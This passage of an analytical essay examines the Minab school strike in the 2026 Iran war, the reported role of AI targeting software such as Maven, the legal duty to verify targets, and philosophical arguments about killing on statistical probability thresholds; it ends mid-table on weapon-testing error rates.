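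Reported death tolls range from about 120 to at least 175, partly because some count only children. The Decoder estimates that 120 children died. Bloomberg's investigation counted at least 123 children among more than 150 dead, and the UN mission counted at least 156 dead, most of them children. Some early totals were higher. Just Security gives at least 165 pupils, teachers and parents, and The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) gave at least 175 people in March. Völkerrechtsblog reports at least 165 schoolgirls killed, but it appears to have applied an early total for all victims to the girls alone. The UN mission and Bloomberg had months longer to investigate, so their totals are probably more reliable, though both are minimums.

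The school was one of more than 1,000 targets hit in the first 24 hours (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*), an average of more than one every 90 seconds. US forces had hit 5,500 targets by 11 March, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

A preliminary US inquiry found in March that American forces were probably responsible. An official told Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school's site had been hit. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) cites an October Bloomberg report that the full findings had been nearly finished for months and that Pete Hegseth's advisers meant to withhold them until after the midterm elections on 3 November. Much of what is public about the planning therefore comes from unnamed officials, while satellite images, videos and missile fragments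 support the account of the building and the weapon.

### The role of AI

US officials have confirmed that they used AI in the campaign to process intelligence and help analysts identify possible targets. They have not said whether any program scored the school or placed it on a list. The preliminary inquiry attributed the mistake to human error, and officials said AI was unlikely to have caused it.

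News accounts differ on how much the software did. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, does not directly create targets but works with the Maven Smart System to identify points of interest. The Decoder reported that Claude, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Neither account shows that Claude suggested the school.

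Bloomberg later reported a larger role for AI. Officials involved in the unpublished review said that overreliance on AI contributed to the strike, along with outdated intelligence and staff cuts. Maven had cut staff work on target lists from hours to minutes. Some people at Central Command reportedly expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence about the site, but it did not. This is hard to reconcile with CNN's report of repeated alerts, unless the alerts were in a different program or concerned the age of records in general.

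Officially, the Pentagon says only that the incident remains under investigation, so the headline of Erfan's summary, that the Pentagon blames AI, overstates its position. Palantir, which makes Maven, told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, Palantir added a feature to re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag errors that human reviewers had missed.

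The public evidence indicates that people created the incorrect record and failed to correct it, and that at least some of their colleagues relied on software to catch such mistakes. A higher confidence threshold would probably not have saved the school, because any program that treated the database entry as reliable would have scored the building highly. The doubt rule protects a building only if someone doubts that it is military.

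### Why confidence may be no defence

Just Security's analysis argues that failing to verify the school's status breached Article 57 independently of the breach of distinction. It treats the duty to verify as customary law, which would bind the United States too. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) similarly describes the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions.

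The argument depends on whether the planners could feasibly have checked again. The school was a fixed building, so it would still have been there after another check. Its new use was visible in unclassified satellite images, and the school had been online for years. According to Just Security, US forces could readily observe the area, and US doctrine already told targeting staff to use current data and review all sources instead of accepting an inherited label. If a further check was feasible and nobody made it, the planners breached the duty, however sure they were.

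A planner's confidence could still matter to distinction, since the United States accepts a reasonable belief held in good faith. But whether a belief is reasonable depends partly on the checks behind it, so a planner who ignored an alert about old data would find it harder to rely on this defence.

Marko Milanovic, an international lawyer cited by Völkerrechtsblog, noted that journalists identified the school from public sources alone. A defender of the planners could answer that the journalists had the benefit of hindsight. They knew which building to examine, while the planners had more than a thousand targets and did not know which records were wrong. The Defense Intelligence Agency had also given Iran's navy a lower priority than its missiles, according to The New York Times.

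This defence would be stronger if Iran had dictated the timing. The United States and Israel chose when to begin, and they could have checked a fixed site well before the first launch. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting for strikes on the first day of a campaign. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, said there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence. The case for a breach of Article 57 is strong unless the unpublished findings show that staff rechecked the site or had a good reason not to.

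The UN mission described the failure to identify the school as "beyond mere negligence" (quoted in Anzalone, 2026, *UN Report*) and found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime. *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (Opinio Juris, 2026) and *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran* (Rona, 2026) criticise the mission's case for that finding, but a breach of the duty to verify does not require a crime.

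### A precaution rule for software

Armed forces could program targeting software to withhold a recommendation until a target meets certain conditions, whatever its score. The invented settings below show what such a rule might contain.

| Condition | Possible setting |
|---|---|
| Age of data | Someone has confirmed the target's use from new evidence within 90 days for a building, or 10 minutes for a vehicle |
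| Independent sources | At least two sources support the classification, and neither relies on the other |
| Authenticity | Each image has a valid digital signature, a date and a location |
| Fresh look | Operators have a new image after each strike and before the next |

An age limit is the easiest of these to express as a number. Suppose a label is 99% reliable when new, and 3% of the sites that are still military turn civilian each year. After seven years, the chance that the label is still right is 0.99 × 0.97^7, or just under 80%. A program could lower a label's probability in this way as the record ages. But someone would have to estimate the rate for each type of site, because an underground bunker rarely turns civilian, while an office building can change tenants in a week.

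The program must also count from the date when someone last compared the label with new evidence. Staff opened the Minab record several times, so a field showing its last review could have looked recent even without such a comparison. If CNN's sources are right about the alerts, the software should also block an out-of-date target instead of displaying a warning that busy staff can dismiss. A commander could be allowed to override the block in an emergency by giving a written reason.

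Counting sources is easier than deciding whether they are independent. Software can trace two records to the same original report, but it is much less able to detect that two analysts, looking at different pictures, both assumed that a building beside a naval base was part of it.

Authenticity matters because an enemy can alter an image or generate a false one, perhaps to draw fire onto a hospital or to make a command post look like a clinic. A camera can attach a digital signature, a code that lets software check, with a yes-or-no result, whether anyone has changed the file. But a valid signature does not prove that the scene was real, since the camera may have photographed a plywood tank. Many useful public images, such as photographs on a school's website, have no signature. Ignoring them would discard some of the best evidence that a site is civilian, so it would be better to require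 signatures only for evidence in favour of an attack. Even unsigned evidence of civilian use should prompt another look.

An authentic image can also mislead if it has the wrong date. There is no suggestion that anyone forged the images of Minab, and a signature check would not have prevented the strike. The age and authenticity checks therefore need to be used together.

The condition about further strikes follows from the duty to cancel or suspend an attack under Article 57(2)(b). After the first missile hit the school, staff began telephoning parents to collect their children. According to Just Security, investigators still had to establish whether anyone reassessed the target before the later missiles arrived, or whether the strikes followed a preset plan. If a ship had launched all the missiles together, a new image would have helped only if operators could still divert them. A rule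 requiring operators to check the target again would therefore need to address the time between launches as well as the age of the image.

While the attacker waits for a new image, soldiers who survived the first strike on a real command post may escape or move equipment. A force could set different waiting periods for fixed buildings and mobile launchers, but it would still have to determine whether a blurred group of figures in the new image was a rescue party.

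Most of these settings can be numbers or yes-or-no tests. Feasibility cannot be a fixed number, because a check that takes one analyst five minutes today may be impossible tomorrow if the satellite link fails. The settings would work best as a floor, like a minimum score. Otherwise a 90-day limit could become an excuse for ignoring yesterday's report that a school had opened.

A Völkerrechtsblog post argues that the duty to verify extends to the software. On this view, a commander cannot meet the duty merely by placing a person at the end of the process if opaque or poorly tested programs select what that person sees. Commanders cannot inspect every weight in a neural network, but they can insist on test results from similar conditions and on seeing which records a recommendation relied on and how old those records are.

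### Faster targeting and feasible checks

Software that produces more targets leaves less time to check each one unless the checks also become faster. Suppose 20 analysts each work 12 hours a day. They have almost two and a half hours for each target if there are 100 a day, but only about 14 minutes if there are 1,000. An army might then argue that a two-hour check was no longer practicable.

The better reading is that feasibility covers the choice of how many targets to approve, because Article 57 applies to those who plan attacks as well as those who carry them out. Otherwise, an army could reduce its legal duties by making its target list longer. Planners who can check only 100 targets properly should usually start with those 100. They may have to move faster if the enemy is firing on a city, and the phrase "circumstances at the time" allows this. States could still disagree about how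 far an attacker may create its own need for haste, since the usual definition of feasibility does not address it.

Speed also counts as a military reason for fewer checks only if it brings some military benefit. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that armies use targeting systems mainly to generate as many strikes on valuable targets as possible, and that leaders have "conflated speed/scale with military victory". If he is right, some of the haste in Iran had a weaker military justification than commanders believed.

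AI can also make more checks feasible. Suppose a program applies the second check from the earlier example to a list of 1,000 targets, 10 of which are protected. On average, it would flag nine of the protected sites and 99 of the 990 lawful targets. Reviewing all 108 for an hour each would take less than half of the 240 hours that the 20 analysts have in a day. The program would probably still miss one protected site, but the analysts could find the other nine without examining all 1,000 targets by hand.

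Palantir's new feature suggests that such checks are feasible, although it does not prove that Central Command had one on 28 February. The duty depends on the means available at the time, so a poorer army would not breach it merely by lacking such software. An army that can search for a thousand targets overnight will find it much harder to argue that it had no time to compare them with a public map.

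## Moral objections to killing on a probability

Suppose an army has made every feasible check, and there is still a 5% chance that the man it is about to kill is a civilian. Most of the legal standards described earlier would allow the attack. Some philosophers would still ask where the 95% came from, because they think a high probability can be the wrong kind of reason for harming someone. Their argument began with puzzles about trials.

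### Prisoners and buses

In one puzzle, adapted from an example by the law professor Charles Nesson, 100 prisoners are in a yard. A film shows 99 of them attacking a guard while one stands aside, but it is too blurred to show their faces. Prosecutors charge a prisoner picked at random. The chance that he took part is 99%, well above the 90% or so that judges equate with proof beyond a reasonable doubt. Most people still think a court should acquit him.

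*Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) discusses two versions of a case in which a bus causes harm. In one, a witness who is right about 70% of the time identifies the bus as the Blue Bus Company's. In the other, nobody saw whose bus it was, but the company owns 70% of the buses in the area. Courts accept the witness's evidence but typically refuse to hold the company liable on market share alone, although both kinds of evidence would be wrong equally often.

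A targeting team can face the same choice. An informant's report about a particular man might make it 95% likely that he is a fighter. The team would reach the same figure if it knew only that 95 of the 100 men in his camp were fighters. The objection to relying on the camp's numbers has two premises:

- Deliberately harming a person because of what he is or does requires evidence about him.
- A probability that comes only from his membership of a group is evidence about the group.

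If both are true, no percentage based on membership alone is high enough to justify killing him. The argument depends largely on what makes evidence "about him", and philosophers disagree about that.

Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, suggests that evidence of liability should be causally connected to the fact it is used to prove. In one example, a weaving taxi forces a woman off the road in a town where Red Cab owns six in ten of the taxis. If a witness reports that the taxi looked red, the taxi's color would explain the report. If Red Cab had thrown its drivers a drunken party that evening, the party would explain the accident. Red Cab's share of the town's taxis has no such connection to the accident, so a jury that relied on it would be right only by luck. In another example, two men independently fire shotguns at a third. One fires 95 pellets and the other five,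 and a single pellet kills the victim. Thomson is uncomfortable with convicting the first man of murder, even though there is a 95% probability that he fired the fatal pellet.

Enoch and his co-authors call a belief sensitive if the person would probably not have held it had it been false. If the bus had belonged to another company, the witness would probably not have called it a Blue Bus bus, but Blue Bus would still have owned 70% of the buses. They compare this with a lottery. Someone whose ticket has a one-in-a-million chance of winning does not know that it has lost, but someone who checks the numbers in a newspaper does, even if the risk of a misprint means that both are equally likely to be right.

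The philosopher Sarah Moss argues that legal proof requires knowledge. In her view, anyone judging a person has a moral duty to keep in mind that he may be an exception to the statistics, and a court that has not ruled this out does not know that he is guilty. Smartt (2020), in *Reconsidering the rule of consideration*, rejects this account and argues that it depends on that duty, which Moss calls the rule of consideration. If so, the account cannot show by itself that statistics are a bad basis for harming people, because it already assumes a moral rule about how to use them. An army that accepted the rule would need a reason to think the man in the camp was not one of the five civilians, and learning that the camp held 99 fighters instead of 95 would not provide one.

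### Signature strikes

The United States has killed people on similar evidence. *The enduring problem of grey drone violence* describes how the CIA spent years attacking suspects in Pakistan's tribal areas identified by their behaviour. These signature strikes appear to have stopped there. *Targeted killings and signature strikes* summarises a legal analysis by Kevin Jon Heller, which concludes that some signature strikes clearly comply with the principle of distinction, while others violate it or would require evidence that the United States is unlikely to have before the attack.

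The philosophical tests also give different results for different signatures. The ones below are illustrations.

| Signature | Would being a fighter help to explain it? | Would it probably be absent if he were a civilian? |
|---|---|---|
| He is loading rockets onto a launcher | Yes | Yes |
| He shares a messaging group with a known militant | Perhaps | Often not, since relatives and neighbours do too |
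| He is a man of fighting age in a district that militants control | No | No |

A signature can therefore be good evidence about an individual even if nobody knows his name. The danger is greatest when the signature consists mainly of where someone lives or whom he meets. E-International Relations' *Death by Data* recounts how a drone killed Salem, the brother-in-law of Faisal bin ali Jaber, in 2012, in what was probably a signature strike. Salem had preached against al-Qaeda days earlier. Someone who argues with militants may spend as much time near them as someone who joins them.

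Another case is weaker evidence against signature strikes. In January 2015 an American strike killed an al-Qaeda leader, Ahmad Farouq, along with two hostages, Warren Weinstein and Giovanni Lo Porto. According to *What’s Wrong with “Signature Strikes”?*, the US government was not entirely certain whom it was targeting. But the strike did hit a member of al-Qaeda. The hostages died because the attackers did not know they were there, a mistake they could have made even if they had known Farouq's name.

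Enoch and his co-authors do not think courts should value knowledge for its own sake. They ask readers to choose between two legal systems for their own children. In one, courts convict only when they know that the accused is guilty, and in the other, courts rely on statistics but convict fewer innocent people. They think choosing the first would be a kind of fetishism. *Does Legal Epistemology Rest on a Mistake?*, a later paper by Enoch and co-authors, develops this complaint about "knowledge-fetishism".

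Their own reason for distrusting statistics is about incentives. Suppose 1,000 people attend a stadium event and only ten have bought tickets. If courts convict people of gatecrashing on that figure alone, a man at the gate gains almost nothing by paying, because he can expect a conviction either way. If an army attacks men because most men in their district are fighters, a man cannot protect himself by staying out of the war, as he could if the army attacked only men who handle rockets. An army therefore has a selfish reason to prefer evidence that depends on what people choose to do. This reason weakens if the army keeps its signatures secret, because people then have to guess which behavior is safe by looking at who has died.

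### Whether all identification is statistical

The best reply is that every identification relies on a generalisation. The witness's 70% reliability is a statistic, and a soldier who recognises a uniform assumes that people who wear it are usually soldiers. Krauss (2022), in *Against the Alleged Insufficiency of Statistical Evidence*, argues that statistics alone should be enough even for a criminal conviction.

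Thomson accepts that confidence in any causal explanation may ultimately rest on statistics. If the witness often mistakes other colors for red, his report is weak evidence. But those statistics still concern the link between his report and this taxi. Thomson also allows that statistics can be individual evidence. If a firm's workforce has a very different racial mix from the local population, an intention to discriminate would explain both that difference and the firm's refusal to hire a particular applicant.

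A targeting score can combine evidence about a man with statistics about the people around him. When a man loads a rocket, his action causes the pixels that raise the score, so the score is partly evidence about him. But the score can also include the base rate of fighters in his district, which is not evidence about him. *The Blue Bus Paradox is not about Statistics* (2026) argues that the law should admit a starting probability only if it reflects a stable causal disposition of the person or system in question. The base rate fails this test because the share of fighters among a man's neighbours is not a disposition of his.

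Ignoring the base rate entirely would be dangerous, though. In the earlier example of a 95% accurate program, an analyst who overlooked how rare fighters were would assume that nearly everyone it flagged was a fighter, when only 28% were. An army could avoid both problems with a rule that is asymmetric, as the doubt rule is. A low base rate could count in a person's favour, but a high one would never be sufficient grounds for attacking him.

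War also differs from a trial in ways that weaken the objection. Attacking a soldier is not a punishment, and the law makes him a target because he belongs to a group. Holding back can also lead to deaths. *Justice in epistemic gaps* (Ross, 2021) uses civil cases about drugs and industrial negligence to argue that a court's refusal to act on statistics can be a serious injustice to the person who suffered the harm. Villagers shelled every night from a nearby camp could make a similar complaint about an army that waits for evidence on each man in the camp. The objection has more force when planners have months to investigate one man at home.

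If an army bombs a camp of 100 men, knowing that 95 are fighters and five are civilians, lawyers will ask whether five civilian deaths are excessive. If snipers instead kill the same 100 men one at a time, each target has a 95% chance of being a fighter, and nobody has to justify the five civilian deaths.

### A thousand targets at 90%

Suppose an army attacks 1,000 people whose estimated probability of being a lawful target meets its 90% threshold, and the estimates are perfectly calibrated. If they all score exactly 90%, the army should expect to attack 100 protected people, and fewer if some score higher. If the errors are independent, the total will probably be between 80 and 120, and the chance of no errors is effectively zero. If many errors share a cause, such as one mislabelled set of training images, the total could be much further from 100.

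One objection is that wrongful deaths accumulate across strikes. Whoever sets the threshold knows that it will lead to about 100 wrongful deaths in 1,000 strikes. Knowingly causing those deaths seems far worse than making 1,000 honest judgements, each with a small risk of error. A threshold could therefore be wrong even if every strike under it looked reasonable.

If 1,000 officers each attacked at 90% certainty, they would also kill about 100 protected people. Each could reasonably believe that his own target was lawful, just as an author can believe every sentence in a book while expecting it to contain mistakes. A commander who knew the officers' error rate and let them continue would know as much about the expected deaths as someone who had set a threshold. The objection to a threshold therefore applies to any campaign of that size and reliability, whether or not anyone has written down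 a number.

In *Risky Killing*, Lazar (2017) argues that killing an innocent person is worse the more likely it was, from the killer's point of view, that the act would do so. In his main example, a demolition worker blows up a building and kills a man trapped inside. In one version, she thought there was a 1% chance that anyone was there. In the other, she had heard a voice and thought the chance was 80%. The man dies in both, but Lazar thinks she wrongs him more in the second because she shows less respect for his life and makes his safety depend more on luck, having shown that she would go ahead at any risk up to 80%.

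A critic could say that the extra risk makes the worker more blameworthy without making the killing itself any worse. Lazar replies that a killing can be a more serious wrong without the killer being more blameworthy. If someone had secretly given the worker a drug that made her reckless, she might be blameless and still have wronged the man more seriously.

Lazar holds that killing 100 people who each had a 10% chance of being innocent is less wrong than killing 100 people known to be innocent. To illustrate, he scores the wrongness of intentionally killing an innocent person at 100 if the killer was certain the victim was innocent and at 50 if the killer was certain the victim was a legitimate target. The score changes linearly with the killer's confidence between those two points. The table applies these numbers to 1,000 attacks.

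| Chance that each target is lawful | Expected innocent deaths | Wrongness of each death | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10 | 50.5 | 505 |
| 90% | 100 | 55 | 5,500 |
| 80% | 200 | 60 | 12,000 |
| 50% | 500 | 75 | 37,500 |

Knowingly killing 100 innocent people would score 10,000, so the campaign with a 90% threshold is a little over half as bad. Lowering the threshold to 80% would double the expected innocent deaths but more than double the total wrong. Lazar calls the numbers an artificial aid. He thinks the true curve gets steeper as innocence becomes more likely, which would make low thresholds look even worse.

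Another of Lazar's examples casts doubt on treating each strike as a separate act, as these figures do. Suppose there is an 80% chance that one person is in the building, and it is equally likely to be any of ten people, including Bruce. The chance that Bruce is inside is 8%. Lazar thinks that if Bruce dies, the worker has wronged him as much as if Bruce had been the only person who might have been inside, because what matters is the chance of killing somebody innocent. He calls this a tricky question and says he has no settled view on it.

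If choosing a threshold for 1,000 strikes counts as a single act, the chance that it will kill an innocent person is practically 100%. By the reasoning in the Bruce example, each victim would then have almost as strong a complaint as someone whom the army had knowingly killed. The same reasoning seems to give people killed on the roads a similar complaint against the government, which knows when it sets a speed limit that some people will die under it. But Lazar treats driving as a special case. Drivers impose risks on one another, everyone benefits from the arrangement, and people would agree to it if asked, whereas civilians in an enemy town have no such arrangement with the air force attacking them.

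A more plausible view is that the strike itself is what wrongs each victim, and that the person who sets the threshold has an additional duty because they can see the total number of innocent deaths and change it. If raising the threshold from 90% to 95% would save about 50 innocent people and let a few minor targets escape, that person would have to justify not raising it, a choice that an officer looking at one target does not face.

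In an earlier article, Lazar (2015) used the same argument to explain why killing civilians is worse than killing soldiers. Someone who kills an innocent civilian has almost always taken a greater risk of killing an innocent person than someone who kills an innocent soldier. A civilian whom an army sincerely mistakes for a fighter is an exception, because the army thought he was probably not innocent. Lazar bases the risk on what the killer sincerely believed, not on what a reasonable person would have believed. An officer who trusts an overconfident score of 0.99 that the victim is a fighter therefore wrongs him less, in this respect, than one who knows the true chance is 70%.

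Armies could also estimate the number of these deaths in advance by adding up the chance of error for every target on a list. Planners normally leave the target out of a casualty estimate, so their estimates would not include the 100 misidentified people.

### Dignity and the price of a life

Opponents of autonomous weapons often appeal to dignity. According to Trabucco and Heller in *Beyond the Ban*, the main objection of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of human rights groups, is that letting machines use lethal force is incompatible with human dignity. One possible version of the argument is that killing can respect a person's dignity only if the killer recognises him as a human being, and that software does not recognise anyone in this sense.

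Trabucco and Heller reply that if machines came to obey the law better than soldiers, a ban would mean choosing more death over less "simply because humans are doing the killing". Defenders of the objection can answer that how people are killed matters as well as how many. But the objection would also condemn a good deal of ordinary warfare. A gun crew that shells a wood does not recognise its victims as individuals either, and an officer who spends 20 seconds confirming that a target is male barely does. As in the question about choosing a legal system for one's children, parents in a town under attack would have a strong reason to prefer whichever attacker made fewer mistakes.

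Another objection based on dignity is to the calculation itself. Immanuel Kant distinguished things that have a price, which people can exchange for something of equal value, from persons, who have a dignity that nothing can replace. On this view, nobody may weigh a life against a military gain. Schmitt and Schauss's formula requires this weighing, because its threshold depends on how bad it would be to kill a civilian compared with how good it would be to kill a fighter. Tribe had a related worry about stating a percentage in trials.

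The strongest answer is that an army that declines to state a number still acts on one. Lazar shows how to work it out. If the demolition worker goes ahead at an 80% risk of killing an innocent person, she treats avoiding that death as worth at most 1.25 times the profit from clearing the site. If she goes ahead at a 1% risk, she may value it at up to 100 times the profit. Similarly, a unit that attacks whenever it is at least 75% sure that the target is a fighter, and never otherwise, acts as though killing a civilian were three times as bad as sparing a fighter. With a 90% cut-off, the ratio is nine to one.

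This answer has two limits. First, if officers attack at a 60% probability one day and refuse at 90% the next, no single ratio describes their decisions, although such inconsistency does not show respect for the people they kill. Second, the ratio may not be anyone's reason for acting. Haque's floor, for example, forbids a soldier to kill someone who is probably a civilian, however great the gain. A mathematician could derive a ratio from that floor, but a soldier who obeys it is following a duty, without assigning a value to anyone's life.

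The objection to assigning a value to lives is therefore much stronger against the formula than against thresholds in general. A 95% threshold sets how sure an attacker must be. An army could adopt it because it thinks people are entitled to that much care, without assigning a value to anyone's life.

### Values with no common scale

Some philosophers object to the formula for a different reason. They argue that military gain and civilian death are incommensurable, meaning that no common scale measures both. A standard test is to check whether slightly improving one option settles the choice. Suppose an officer cannot say whether destroying a bridge is worth a 10% risk of killing a family. If the gain and the risk were exactly equal in value, a slightly larger gain, such as one more truck on the bridge, would justify attacking. Usually it would not, so it seems that neither is better and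 that they are not equal either.

If that is right, the formula has no exact answer in such cases, because it requires a ratio that does not exist. Some comparisons are still easy. Risking a family's lives to destroy an empty truck is plainly worse than taking the same risk to stop rockets about to hit a school. Commanders might agree that 40% certainty is too low for attacking a suspected launcher, and that requiring 99.9% is too strict when the launcher is about to fire, but still find no fact that settles whether to require 70% or 90%.

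The lack of a common scale for the values at stake is a good reason not to present a threshold as the result of a calculation, but it does not justify commanders leaving the threshold unset. If they do, a programmer's default setting or each officer's mood will determine it.

### Comparing machines with soldiers

Trabucco and Heller collect evidence that soldiers often cannot tell fighters from civilians, an ability that arguments against targeting software often take for granted. They cite a 2018 report by Larry Lewis, which found that human misidentification caused nearly half of all civilian casualties in the war in Afghanistan. In the 1991 Gulf War, friendly fire caused 24% of American casualties and accounted for 27 of the 35 American tanks and fighting vehicles destroyed.

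These figures are shares of the harm, not error rates. If soldiers made 10,000 attacks and misidentified the target in 50, those 50 could account for half of the civilian casualties. The share of losses from friendly fire was high in 1991 partly because Iraqi forces destroyed so few American vehicles. To compare soldiers with a program that wrongly flags 5% of civilians, researchers would need to know how many civilians the soldiers looked at and correctly left alone, which armies rarely record.

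Psychological research explains how such mistakes happen. Soldiers who expect to meet the enemy are more likely to take an unknown vehicle for a hostile one. In experiments by Jessica Witt and James Brockmole, people holding a gun were more likely to think others were holding guns too. Fatigue, noise, heat and fear also make judgement worse.

Trabucco and Heller describe a case from Afghanistan in which several of these errors combined. American soldiers saw people cutting grass in an area where insurgents had attacked. The soldiers mistook their sickles for guns. They also thought the people were men because they saw no headscarves; the women were using theirs to carry the grass. The soldiers killed one person and injured four, all aged between six and 17.

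A machine does not get tired or frightened, and it can keep watching when a soldier might fire to save his own life. Trabucco and Heller add that it will not assume people are hostile because it expects to find the enemy, but this is too optimistic. A program trained on data in which half the people are fighters has a similar expectation built in, and one trained on thousands of examples of rifles but none of sickles may make the same mistake as the soldiers.

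In 2022, Trabucco and Heller found no systematic comparison of soldiers and machines. They proposed breaking each legal judgement into tasks and testing both on each task. For example, to avoid wrongly attacking a lorry full of building supplies, an attacker has to recognise that it is a vehicle, that it is a lorry, that it is civilian, and that it is not carrying ammunition. If an attacker got each step right 95% of the time, and the errors were independent, it would get all four right only 81% of the time. The 2024 figures for Project Maven and human analysts offer a limited comparison, but they do not show how often either would have attacked a civilian.

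Suppose such tests showed that soldiers kill ten people by mistake in every 100 attacks and a machine kills six. If a rule allowed machines no more than three such errors, soldiers would keep making the attacks, and four more people would die by mistake in every 100 than if the machine were used. Trabucco and Heller argue that a state with the better machine would have a legal duty to use it, because attackers must take feasible precautions in choosing their weapons. If they are right, a machine should be compared with the best means available, which might be a soldier and a machine together.

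The machine could still cause more deaths despite its lower error rate. If it makes 1,000 attacks in the time soldiers need for 100, it will wrongly attack 60 people at an error rate of 6%, while the soldiers will wrongly attack ten at 10%. Its errors may also have a single cause, because every copy of a program has the same fault until someone finds it, whereas a tired soldier's mistakes end with that soldier's shift. A soldier's fear for his life may excuse a hasty shot, and an army cannot offer that excuse for a machine.

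Umbrello and Wood, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Contextual Nature of Hors de Combat Status*, give another reason for a stricter standard. The law forbids attacks on anyone who is *hors de combat*, or out of the fight, which includes anyone in the enemy's power. They imagine a column of tanks that meets infantry who have only rifles and no radio. The infantry cannot harm the tanks or anyone else, so Umbrello and Wood argue that the tank crews should treat them as out of the fight. A more powerful machine will more often face opponents in that position, so it must recognise more people as protected.

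This interpretation is much broader than the usual one. Air forces routinely attack soldiers who cannot shoot back, and Umbrello and Wood admit that they have no direct answer to the objection that an army may lawfully attack troops on a train far from the front. Trabucco and Heller reply that a machine need only recognise clear signs of surrender, such as a white flag. Their reply addresses surrender but not the argument about powerless soldiers who have not surrendered.

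Matching the human error rate is best treated as a minimum standard. There is little reason to use a machine that makes more mistakes than soldiers in the same situation, and even one that makes fewer may still be unacceptable if the army uses it to attack many more people or could easily have waited for a clearer view.

### What a better number would fix

If an army had a program with perfectly calibrated scores and attacked only people who were at least 99.9% likely to be lawful targets, complaints that the threshold was too low or the scores unreliable would no longer apply. The program would probably outperform any soldier. The risk of wrongful deaths would still add up over many attacks, though less than at a lower threshold. In 1,000 attacks at exactly 99.9%, the army would expect one wrongful death, and the chance of at least one would be 63%. No human army could do better, so anyone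 who finds that unacceptable is objecting to war on that scale.

The objection to statistical evidence would remain if the 99.9% were based only on where the targets lived. A higher threshold would not answer it, but the army could do so by requiring at least one piece of evidence about what each person had done, as well as a minimum probability. The objections about price and incommensurability would also remain, but only against a threshold calculated by trading off lives against military gains.

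The objection that no machine may decide to kill a human being would still apply however accurate the probability scores became. It is an objection to autonomous weapons, and applies equally to those with no stated threshold. It would not rule out a 99.9% minimum probability in a program that only advises an officer, as long as the officer really decides.

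## Who sets a threshold, tests it and answers for its errors

An army that wants a minimum probability in its targeting software needs someone to choose the figure and someone to check that the software meets it. Courts or investigators may later have to decide who answers for people killed by mistake. International law does not set the figure, so a legislature, a defence ministry, a commander, an engineer or the software company could choose it.

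### Who could choose the number

| Who chooses | Where the number appears | Who can see and challenge it |
|---|---|---|
| Legislature | A statute | The public and the courts, unless the figure is in a classified annex |
| Defence ministry | A directive or a purchasing requirement | Anyone the ministry allows, and often auditors and legislators |
| Commander | Rules of engagement | Superior officers and military lawyers |
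| Engineer | A default setting | The development team, unless the contract requires disclosure |
| Supplier | Contract terms or limits built into the product | The company and its customer |

Legislators could not realistically set a threshold for every sensor and terrain, but they could require the ministry to do so and to report how often the system had been wrong. A commander can adjust a threshold much faster. That helps when conditions change, but it also lets a commander who is short of targets lower the threshold, as reportedly happened with Lavender. A ministry could prevent this by letting commanders raise its threshold but not lower it.

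The case for keeping the threshold secret is fairly weak. An enemy who learns that a program recommends targets at 0.90 still does not know how to disguise a tank so that it scores below 0.90. An enemy with a copy of the program could find out by testing disguises, so the program needs more protection than the threshold. A published threshold is of little use to outsiders unless the ministry also publishes error rates, because a score of 0.90 may not correspond to a 90% probability.

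Ministries have published numerical limits on weapon errors before. In 2008 the US Department of Defense announced that after 2018 its forces would use only cluster munitions that left no more than 1% of their bomblets unexploded. In 2017 the department dropped the deadline, when too few weapons could meet the limit. Publishing the limit allowed critics to see this change, but the department could make it without Congress's permission because the limit was only policy.

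A supplier that restricts how customers use its product may meet resistance. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the Pentagon adopted a policy that vendors must accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. Anthropic refused to remove safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon took coercive measures against the company in February and March 2026. In September a federal appeals court upheld one of these measures, Anthropic's designation as a supply-chain risk. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in November that the majority had accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. A minimum confidence score that the customer could not change would invite the same objection, although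 this dispute did not concern a confidence threshold.

### Legal review under Article 36

Article 36 of AP I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States is not a party to the treaty but reviews weapons under its own policy. States do not have to publish the results, and only a minority have disclosed that they systematically conduct such reviews.

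Reviewers consider how forces will normally use the weapon. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper first published in October 2025 and reissued in March 2026, argues that reviewers must be able to understand, predict and explain what an autonomous weapon system will do. It adds that a state must review a weapon again after any modification that alters its function or effects, including changes that result from machine learning.

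On that view, lowering a threshold could require a new review. In the first section's invented test, lowering it from 0.90 to 0.80 raised the number of ordinary buildings on the list from two to five, with the same classifier. A commander who can change the threshold from a menu could therefore take a weapon outside the conditions the reviewers approved. Reviewers could deal with this by approving a range of settings and testing the lowest one.

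Decision-support software may go unreviewed because a program that only recommends targets is not obviously a weapon, though a state could treat it as part of a means or method of warfare. The ICRC's paper does not cover such programs, although Maven and Lavender are both examples.

### What a clean test shows

A reviewer needs to know how often the system mistakes a civilian object for a target, and what share of the objects it selects as targets are civilian. Testers can measure the first rate directly, but the second also depends on how common lawful targets are where the army will use the system.

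Suppose testers show a program 300 civilian lorries, and it misidentifies none of them as a rocket launcher. If its true error rate were 1%, the chance of no errors would be 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%, but not that it is zero, because a program with a true rate of 0.5% would pass the same test more than a fifth of the time.

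For *n* independent trials without an error, the highest error rate consistent with the result at 95% confidence is:

*e* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

This is roughly 3 divided by *n*. Even one error makes the test considerably longer.

| Error rate to rule out | Trials needed with no errors | Trials needed with one error |
|---|---|---|
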